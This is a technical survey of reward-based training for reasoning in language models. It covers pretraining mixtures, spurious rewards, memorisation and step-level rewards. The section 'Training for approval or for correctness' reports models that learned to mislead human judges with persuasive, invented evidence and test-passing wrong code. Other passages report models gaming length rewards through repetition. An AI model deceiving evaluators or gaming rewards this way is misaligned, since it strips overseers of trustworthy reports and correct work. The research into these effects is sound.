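Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, repeated the approach at a much larger scale, on a trillion-parameter base model from Ant Group. They report that this model rarely wrote step-by-step derivations at first, because the tokens that begin them had very low probability, so they designed the first stage of training to amplify rare tokens. When a token's probability has moved too far, their version of clipping limits the size of its learning signal instead of removing it, as ordinary clipping does.

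They also chose a loss that adds up the contributions of all tokens without dividing by length, to encourage longer answers. In a test on a related model with 104 billion parameters, answers grew longer with this loss but stayed about the same length when the team divided by length.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who attributed longer answers to dividing the loss by length. Both results can hold, because the division favours long text among wrong answers and short text among right ones, so its net effect depends on the mix of the two. The undivided loss is closer to plain reward maximisation, since the gradient of the expected reward contains log p(y | x ; θ), which is a sum over all the tokens of the answer. Tang and colleagues' change can therefore be seen more as removing a bias against long answers than as adding one in their favour.

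Answers still grew longer than the problems required. Tang and colleagues found that answers kept getting longer during training even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt, which they call "length inertia". A question whose sampled answers are all correct gives no learning signal about accuracy, so some of this growth probably carried over from harder questions. On the 104-billion-parameter model, raising the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely raised the reward. With a looser format rule, the model added endless garbled text after the answer, until the team required a proper ending.

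After this first stage, the large model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 84.2% on AIME 2026. The smaller one reached about 71% on AIME 2024 after more updates. The team then used a variant of the STaR loop to shorten the reasoning. They sampled several solutions to each question, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut redundant parts, and retrained the original base model on the result. The score on AIME 2024 rose again, to 92.3%, which means much of the removed text had contributed little.

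Tang and colleagues divide the first stage into two phases, which they call discovery and sharpening. Pass@1024 rose during discovery, then levelled off during sharpening while pass@1 kept rising. Researchers disagree on whether such an early rise in pass@1024 shows a new ability.

### How spontaneous was it?

Tang and colleagues list five behaviours that appeared "spontaneously" in the trillion-parameter model: human-sounding asides, structured formatting, checking its own work, pursuing several approaches in parallel, and what they call context anxiety. "Spontaneously" is accurate in one respect, because no one wrote demonstrations of these behaviours for the reward stage and the reward did not score them.

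It fits the written steps much less well. The prompt told the model to "reason step by step", the format reward required a section for thinking, and the team had chosen the loss to make answers longer. Tang and colleagues see the model's numbered headings, such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", as a natural way to organise a long text, and perhaps as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that the prompt contained the word "step" and that worked solutions on the web often number their steps. The "duck duck goose" experiment on Olmo showed how strongly such a phrase can lead a model to produce the kind of text that surrounded it in training.

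The asides point to pretraining even more clearly. In the middle of a proof, the model wrote that it might have "a brain fart", and elsewhere that it would "wing it". Tang and colleagues suspect that these phrases come from internet forums. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't directly favor slang, but slang could still become more common if people on forums tend to use it when they catch a mistake, because it would then accompany corrections that raise accuracy. Tang and colleagues don't test this. They do say that reward can only build on what the model learned in pretraining, and they recommend including a lot of difficult, multi-step material in mid-training, which suggests that their base models had seen plenty of it.

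Model size also made a difference. The team had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and self-checking from the 104-billion-parameter model, but the trillion-parameter model developed both without it. The larger model may have produced these behaviours often enough at the start for training to reinforce them. Counting them in samples taken from both base models before any reward training would test that explanation.

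## What changes when the pretraining data vary and the reward stays the same?

A base model may respond well to reward because its training text already contains the behaviours that reward later makes common. Comparing two finished models gives only weak evidence for this, since they usually differ in size, data and much else. In 2025, three groups of researchers tested it more directly by changing the text that a model learned to imitate, then applying the same reward to each version.

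### Three recognisable formats

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. They pretrained them on mathematical web pages, code and varying amounts of three collections of worked solutions. Other models had written all three collections, each in a format that software can recognise.

| Collection | Solutions | Written by | Format |
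|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function that repeats the question in a comment |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Code between special tags, with a little prose around it |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Ordinary sentences and equations |

All three formats include intermediate steps, two of them as code. The experiment therefore tests which form of reasoning becomes common under reward, and provides little evidence about whether a model reasons in writing at all.

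The team then gave each model a reward of 1 for a right answer to a GSM8K training question and 0 for a wrong one. Most runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO that trains a second network to predict the expected reward. An answer's format did not directly affect its reward.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections used all three formats at first. Within its first pass through the reward questions, it switched to writing almost only TinyGSM code, and its accuracy rose fastest during this switch. Models pretrained on other mixtures also ended up with one dominant format, but not always the same one.

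| Model size | Solutions in the pretraining text | Main format after reward |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three collections | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 1 billion | All three collections | Ordinary sentences |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

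In the second run, the TinyGSM format won even though the model wrote only 28% of its answers in it before training, compared with 62% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. A large difference in accuracy can reverse such a lead quickly. If TinyGSM answers were right twice as often, two rounds of the filtering described earlier would put them ahead.

The third run is harder to explain. Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data hardly changed the mix of formats the model wrote at the start, and answers in the TinyGSM format were still more accurate. Yet the model came to write mostly OpenMathInstruct1 code and ended up less accurate than the model in the second run. With GRPO, the same format became dominant in each of the two runs, so the reversal was probably not specific to PPO. The filtering arithmetic holds each format's accuracy fixed, but real training also improves the answers within a format.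 Perhaps the extra passes over OpenMathInstruct1 made answers in that format improve faster. Zhao and colleagues call the run a failure of reward-based training but do not identify the cause.

Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy reliably predicted which format would dominate after training. Most of the 150-million-parameter runs ended with whichever format had been most accurate after pretraining. In the larger model, ordinary sentences became dominant, although they were the rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a bigger model is better able to solve problems in natural language, while a small one depends on the simpler, more predictable code.

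In the run with all three collections, settling on one format slightly lowered pass@64, although a majority vote over 64 samples became about 5 points more accurate. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some answers in ordinary sentences and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1. The shift toward one format was much weaker under expert iteration, a close relative of STaR. Expert iteration was also less effective than PPO. Starting from a model pretrained on eight passes over TinyGSM, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%.

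When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, PPO still raised its accuracy, so reward did more than choose between formats. The answers also followed TinyGSM's conventions more closely, including the kind of quotation marks around the comment. Those marks don't affect whether the arithmetic is correct, so they presumably became more common because they appeared with better answers.

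The pretraining mixture affected the quality of the reasoning more than the reward did. The team tested the billion-parameter models on MATH-500 after rewarding them only on GSM8K questions. A model pretrained with TinyGSM as its only collection of solutions scored 4.8% before the reward training and 9.6% after it. A model with OpenMathInstruct2 added to its pretraining text rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. The added data raised the score by almost 29 points before any reward, while the reward raised it by about 5 to 10. However, OpenMathInstruct2 includes synthetic problems modelled on the MATH training set, so the gain may come from practice on similar problems as much as from the style of the solutions.

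### When more than one form survives

Reward can leave a model with more than one form of reasoning if different questions suit different forms. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) showed this using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10 and each problem gives them new names, so that a model could not simply rely on the mathematics it already knew. Half of the problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and asked for the result. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could reason forward by applying the operations in order, which is easier for the first kind of problem, or backward by undoing them from the end, which is easier for the second.

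Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions that were all forward, all backward, or an even mixture of both. Each version scored about 80% on problems of two to five steps. They then rewarded each version for right answers on problems of six to nine steps. The version trained on both strategies reached at least 95% on these longer problems, while the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%.

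The mixed model improved mainly by matching the strategy to the problem. When 90% of the reward problems were of the first kind, about 90% of its answers used forward reasoning. Counting strategies alone would have suggested a growing preference for forward reasoning. GSM8K questions are much more alike than these problems, which may be why Zhao and colleagues' models settled on one format. No new format or strategy took over in either study.

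The models had equal scores of about 80%, but they differed in what reward could teach them. The mixed model chose its strategy at random, so it picked the less suitable one half the time. In a set of eight samples, though, there was a 99.6% chance that at least one used the suitable strategy. Reward could then make that strategy the usual choice, which was impossible for a model that had learned only the other one.

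### Two base models and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, began with two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that responded very differently to the same reward. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward was 1 for a right answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for the correct format.

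Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 PPO updates, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. After 250 updates, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers suspected that four behaviours explained the difference.

| Behaviour | What the model writes | Typical phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A check of an intermediate result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
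| Backtracking | A decision to drop an approach that has failed | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | A smaller problem to solve first | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Reasoning from the target back to the given numbers | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." |

GPT-4o-mini counted these behaviours in each model's answers. Before training with reward, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times Qwen's size and seldom backtracked. During that training, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama rarely showed any of the four.

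Counting phrases can miss some of this behaviour. Early in training, Qwen would write that a product was too high. Later it often tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures.

A correlation between two models proves little, so Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama to show the behaviours it lacked. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours. In a step they called priming, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before applying the usual reward.

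| What Llama imitated first | Countdown result after reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| Solutions with all four behaviours but wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |

The placeholder text shows that long answers alone were not enough. The wrong solutions show that Llama did not need correct examples, which agrees with Dacheng Li and colleagues' earlier finding that wrong answers in fine-tuning data do little harm. Here, training with the reward could correct the errors afterwards, because the reward depended on whether Llama's own answers were right. After priming with all four behaviours, this training made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer. Each of the other two persisted when the priming solutions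 paired it only with backtracking.

These tests show that the behaviours helped in combination, but not that each one is necessary, because every behavioural priming set included backtracking. The controls also contained no reasoning, so the priming tests cannot separate the effect of the four behaviours from that of ordinary, linear reasoning.

Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B to search OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for the four behaviours. In a sample of 200,000 documents, even this specialised text seldom contained verification or backtracking. The team then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed the behaviours and one from pages that showed little of them, and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. After continued pretraining on the first set, Llama improved about as much when trained with the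 reward as Qwen-2.5-3B had. After the second set, it improved only a little. The two sets had the same format and length, so the behaviours explain the difference better than practice with written solutions in general.

Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote the first set under instructions to include the behaviours, so this result can't be attributed simply to filtering human text. Llama was imitating a larger relative of the model whose progress it then matched. The experiment shows that the contents of the text matter, but not that the original web pages would have worked as well.

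*OctoThinker* repeats the comparison of the two 3-billion-parameter models on ordinary mathematics problems. As the models were trained with reward, Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama typically gave a final answer without writing any steps first, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its score on GSM8K also fell.

The researchers then varied Llama's mid-training data, using 20 billion tokens each time. Training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, greatly increased how much the model later gained from reward-based training, while FineMath-4plus, another such collection, barely helped. Adding long reasoning examples helped further but made reward-based training unstable. With up to 220 billion tokens of mid-training, Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reward-based training. The benefits of longer mid-training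 often did not show up in standard tests of the base model, so a developer could underrate it before trying the reward.

### Problems with a known structure

Zhang and colleagues had the most complete control because they used the computer-generated problems described earlier. Each problem starts as a graph showing how quantities depend on one another through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A program then turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. The researchers can vary the number of operations separately from the story, and their strict version of pass@k compares a model's written steps with the graph.

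In their first experiment, the team pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. At pass@128, it solved nearly all such problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then trained separate copies with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from different ranges of difficulty.

On problems of the kind already in the pretraining text, reward raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, the results depended on which problems the model was rewarded for solving. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both within that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, with gains of up to 42 points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is wrong.

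Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. This range moves as the model improves, so developers would have to keep measuring it.

Pretraining also affected how much reward could add. The team kept the reward problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in the pretraining text, where problems had at most about ten operations. A larger share gave better final results, but the gain from reward was largest when the share was about 20%. At that level, reward raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the base model could already do more, and reward added less.

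The second experiment tested whether reward could extend a skill to an unfamiliar setting. The pretraining text was mostly zoo problems with two to twenty operations. School problems were rare and, in the main version, had only two operations. During reward training, half of the problems were about schools, with up to twenty operations. The table includes the main version and two variations.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reward training | Effect on school problems |
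|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, with two operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, with two operations | 50% | Strong gains, even at twenty operations |
| 1%, with two operations | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, with two operations | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with two to twenty operations | None | Substantial transfer |

One per cent of the pretraining text, about 100 million tokens, was enough for the model to learn the vocabulary of school problems. Training with reward could then teach it to combine that vocabulary with the long calculations it had learned from zoo problems. With 0.1%, about 10 million tokens, the model had seen too little for this to work.

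The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In the last row, a tenth as much school text was enough when it included long problems as well as short ones, even though the reward problems were all about zoos. The range of problems the rare examples covered mattered as well as their number. The experiment shows that reward can transfer the length of the model's reasoning to a setting where it had seen only short examples. It doesn't show that reward can make the reasoning longer than it was in pretraining, since the zoo problems there already had up to twenty operations.

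### Dividing a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide computing power between mid-training and reward. To compare the two fairly, they estimated the cost of each token. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P arithmetic operations per token, 2P to make the prediction and 4P to work out the update. GRPO takes another 2P to generate the token and 2P for the reference copy of the model to score it, or 10P in total. The equivalent number of mid-training tokens is therefore

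T = (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of reward problems, r is the number of samples for each and L is the number of tokens per sample, including the prompt. With 102,400 problems, six samples each and 2,048 tokens per sample, T is about 2.1 billion.

The mid-training text consisted mainly of problems with 11 to 14 operations, the same range as the reward problems. Giving 80% of the budget to mid-training and 20% to reward produced the best pass@1 on problems in that range. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, the best split was 20% mid-training and 80% reward. In the main comparison, combining the two stages beat reward alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reward alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Imitation therefore seems to have been the more efficient way to learn to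 solve a known kind of problem reliably, while reward was more useful for extending that ability to harder problems.

In a final experiment, the team kept the data fixed and changed the reward to include the written steps:

R = α · (answer score) + (1 − α) · (share of steps correct)

Suppose a five-step solution reaches the right answer but gets one step wrong. With α = 0.2, its reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.84. A solution with four correct steps and a wrong answer gets 0.64. A stricter version gives 1 only if the answer and every step are correct, so both solutions would get 0.

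Rewarding steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, and reduced errors such as missing steps. The mixed reward with α = 0.2 and the strict reward both worked well. Both require the graph behind each problem, which lets software check the steps exactly. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such graph, and a valid proof can take a route that the checker wasn't built to handle.

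### From small models to larger ones

In all three main studies, the data a model had imitated limited which forms of reasoning a reward could make common. Zhao and colleagues' models used formats from their pretraining text. Llama improved with reward on Countdown after it had learned to backtrack and check its work. Zhang and colleagues' models needed some practice with school problems before reward on such problems could help. The reward depended on the answer in each case, but changing the earlier text changed both the form and the accuracy of the reasoning.

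The evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and from mathematics and number puzzles. Programs or other models generated most of the text that changed the results. A larger model trained on more varied text might combine forms of reasoning that a small one keeps separate, so the limits could be looser for larger models. Several larger studies have varied the data used before reward training, though none repeats these experiments exactly.

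In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens. For some models, reasoning examples made up 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned the models on more reasoning examples and rewarded correct answers. The model pretrained with a broad mixture of reasoning data averaged 56.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the model pretrained without it. On AIME 2024, the scores were 45.2% and 12.3%.

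Extra fine-tuning did not make up for the lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Before the reward stage, doubling the fine-tuning raised the average score of the model pretrained without reasoning data from 26.6% to 34.0%, but the weakest model pretrained with it scored 37.3%. Akter and colleagues conclude that reasoning data should come early. But the reasoning data in pretraining came to 200 billion tokens (20% of a trillion), probably far more than even the doubled fine-tuning supplied. The benefit could therefore come from the amount of reasoning text as well as its timing. Because fine-tuning came before the reward stage, we also can't tell how the two base models would have responded to reward directly.

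*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on larger models, seven existing base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reward, raised the average score over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reward applied directly to most of the base models left their AIME scores near zero. Adding science to the mid-training data raised the average by 3 to 6 points, whereas changing the mixture of reward problems changed it by less than 2. With science data in mid-training, reward also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points.

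Training with the reward changed about 5% of the models' weights, in much the same pattern with or without mid-training, but it worked well only after mid-training. These results extend the smaller studies' findings to several model families and beyond mathematics. However, Runwal and colleagues did not control the original pretraining, so they cannot say what the base models lacked.

In a test on a billion-parameter mathematics model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which mainly studies chess, found that more pretraining also helps reward work faster. To find how early reward becomes useful, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026). After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reward raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18% in successful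 runs, though some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onward, reward alone did about as well on GSM8K as fine-tuning on one written solution per problem and then applying reward.

Training with reward improved scores less on the harder MATH problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher both before and after this training, but didn't gain more from it than a model with 1 billion. The smaller model gained much more when it was also trained on 10 billion tokens of mathematics and other reasoning text. On these problems, relevant text affected the gain from reward more than model size did, at least over this narrow range of sizes.

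The early success on GSM8K also depended on the content of the pretraining text. Bansal and colleagues pretrained on DOLMino, the OLMo 2 mid-training collection whose mathematics came almost entirely from other models. Mathematics made up about a fifth of the mixture, so the first 4 billion tokens would have included roughly 800 million tokens of it. Reward could start to work after very little pretraining because the text was rich in worked solutions. The experiment does not show how much ordinary human writing a model would need to reach the same point.

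## What changes when the reward varies and the starting model stays the same?

Researchers can also keep the starting model fixed and change only the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on the same questions with each of five rewards, some of which carried no information about correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

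| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| That most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

### Rewards that ignore correctness

These gains depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward tracked correctness. On AIME 2024, rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

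Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's habit, learned in pretraining, of writing Python code in its answers. Before the reward training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to invent the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

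Other tests partly support this explanation. Making every reply begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. When the team gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the gain disappeared. Under the same restriction, rewarding wrong answers still produced a gain on MATH-500, so code cannot explain all of the improvement. As with Zhao and colleagues' three formats, the result concerns the form the reasoning takes more than whether the model writes it out.

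Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction even though the resulting advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens and ε = 0.2. For a token with a probability of 0.5, clipping blocks further increases above 0.6 and further decreases below 0.4, so the probability tends to return to the middle. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping then blocks only decreases, so tokens that were already very likely become even more likely.

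### Leaked questions and lucky runs

Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it mainly brought out memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems.

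The gains also looked larger than they were because the starting scores were low. Qwen's base models do much worse when a chat template surrounds the question, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers on reward-based training, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the starting scores in those papers with official or standardised ones.

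Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions as test problems that could not have leaked into Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's answers, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, which may have helped, but this doesn't explain why random rewards failed.

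Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. As Qwen trained on wrong rewards, it gave the MATH-500 answers higher probability but predicted the full text less well. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The team located the apparent recall of answers in layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons. But they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. On LiveMathBench, the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The team suggests that better formatting and existing ability explain those gains.

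In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation. In their Qwen run, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect on an update was at least 17 times smaller than the update itself. That comparison is not decisive, because random updates tend to cancel out over time and a steady bias does not. Their training runs are better evidence, since Qwen often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues found the opposite in their main comparison, although their unclipped runs varied a lot with the random seed.

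Chen and colleagues think that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. If n of the G answers to a question are right, correct rewards give those answers a total push of n(G − n)/G, before scaling, while random rewards give them none on average. With 16 answers, the push lost is 4 when 8 are right, but only about 0.9 when either 15 or just one is right, because there was little to learn in those cases. Random rewards therefore do less harm to a strong model than to one that gets half its answers right, but the same is true of a very weak model. The formula can explain why a strong model's training is steadier, but not why its accuracy rises.

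They also found that random rewards improved a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. However, they report signs that both this model's base and its teacher had seen MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise argues that the effect does not require leaked questions, and that a model's existing skill at the task predicts it better than leakage does.

The most informative test since then is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which applied correct and random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, using newly generated word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. At the end of pretraining, the model started at 2.5% of problems solved. Correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards added only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training,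 the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the rest did far worse. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit for OLMo 2.

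Mao and colleagues then trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint still gained more, by 13.7 points against 2.9 on one set of answers, so the difference must come from the model. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

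Leaked answers cannot explain gains on new problems, let alone gains from training on meaningless questions. OLMo 2's mid-training text contained many model-written solutions to school problems, so random updates may sometimes have made the model more reliable at responding to such problems in the way it had already learned. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be this superficial. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, still describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

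Bad labels can still do harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained only on labels verified to be wrong earned about two and a half times as much reward as one trained on clean data, apparently because the labels matched its own mistakes. Its reasoning became shorter and less accurate.

### Training for approval or for correctness

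A reward can also penalize only the errors that a judge notices. Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared such rewards with true correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model trained either on general chat preferences or on people's judgments of such arguments. In the other task, a model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, a setup meant to imitate how people check code.

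People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Correctness had barely improved in any of the three cases, but people approved of more of the answers from after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
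| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests the judges wrote more often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, more answers were correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

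In the published examples, the model names its choice before arguing for it, so the argument could not help it find the answer. Similarly, reasoning placed after the answer did not help Wei and colleagues' models. The reward could improve the argument only by making it more persuasive. The result for programs also shows that an automatic check that is too easy to pass can have the same weakness as a human rating.

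In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported major bugs in the study's code, which they said made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. A flawed rating may still plausibly reward persuasive but wrong explanations, but these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF causes this.

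Olmo 3 reports a more recent comparison, in which Ettinger and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. Its average score rose from 70.1% to 72.7% with preference pairs, to 71.9% with RLVR, and to 74.1% with preference pairs followed by RLVR. Training on preferences therefore does not always reduce accuracy. But these pairs matched a strong model's answers with a weak model's, so the preferred answer was probably correct more often than in pairs that people rate at a glance. Each figure also comes from a single run.

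### Rewarding steps or answers

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues measured how often right answers rest on faulty steps, using a large DeepMind model and GSM8K. A version trained on right final answers alone and a version trained to imitate human-written solutions got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first version's right answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. Adding reward models reduced the share of right answers with a faulty step to as little as 3.4%. Reward models trained on final answers could achieve this as well as those trained on people's labels for each step, because the two kinds largely came to agree.

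In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argued for labelling individual reasoning steps. They collected about 800,000 such labels from people and trained a reward model on them. When it chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, 78.2% of its choices were right, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, so the experiment shows that step scores help to select good reasoning but did not test whether they teach a model to produce it.

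In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues trained models with a score for each step, based on how much the step raised a second model's chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is 30% before a step and 50% after it, the step scores 0.2. A step that merely restates the question scores about 0. Training with these scores raised accuracy by more than 6 points over training with a reward model for final answers, and needed about a fifth as many samples.

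DeepSeek nevertheless decided against step rewards for R1. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge one automatically, and they warned that a model in training would exploit a learned judge. Step scores worked well for Zhang and colleagues' synthetic arithmetic, where software could check every step. DeepSeek later rewarded the reasoning itself for proofs, which have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a trained grader scored whole proofs for rigour, and another model checked that the faults it found were real. With many attempts per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The evidence suggests that a model learns to write sound steps more reliably when the reward depends on the steps as well as the answer.

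### Rewards that depend on length

Edward Yeo and colleagues put length itself into the reward in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). With a plain reward for right answers, some models' reasoning grew until it overran the length limit, and accuracy fell. The team therefore made the reward depend on the number of tokens ℓ, up to a maximum L:

r(ℓ) = r_L + ½ (r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πℓ / L))

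The reward changes smoothly from r₀ for the shortest answer to r_L for the longest, and both values differ for right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward falls from 2 to 1 for right answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. At half the maximum length, a right answer earns 1.5 and a wrong one −5. The model earns the most by answering briefly when it can solve the problem and by continuing to try when it can't.

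This kept length under control and made training more stable. With enough training, however, the models learned to lengthen wrong answers simply by repeating themselves, and the team had to add a penalty for repetition. A reward for length only encourages more tokens, so the model still needs the reward for correctness to learn to use them well.

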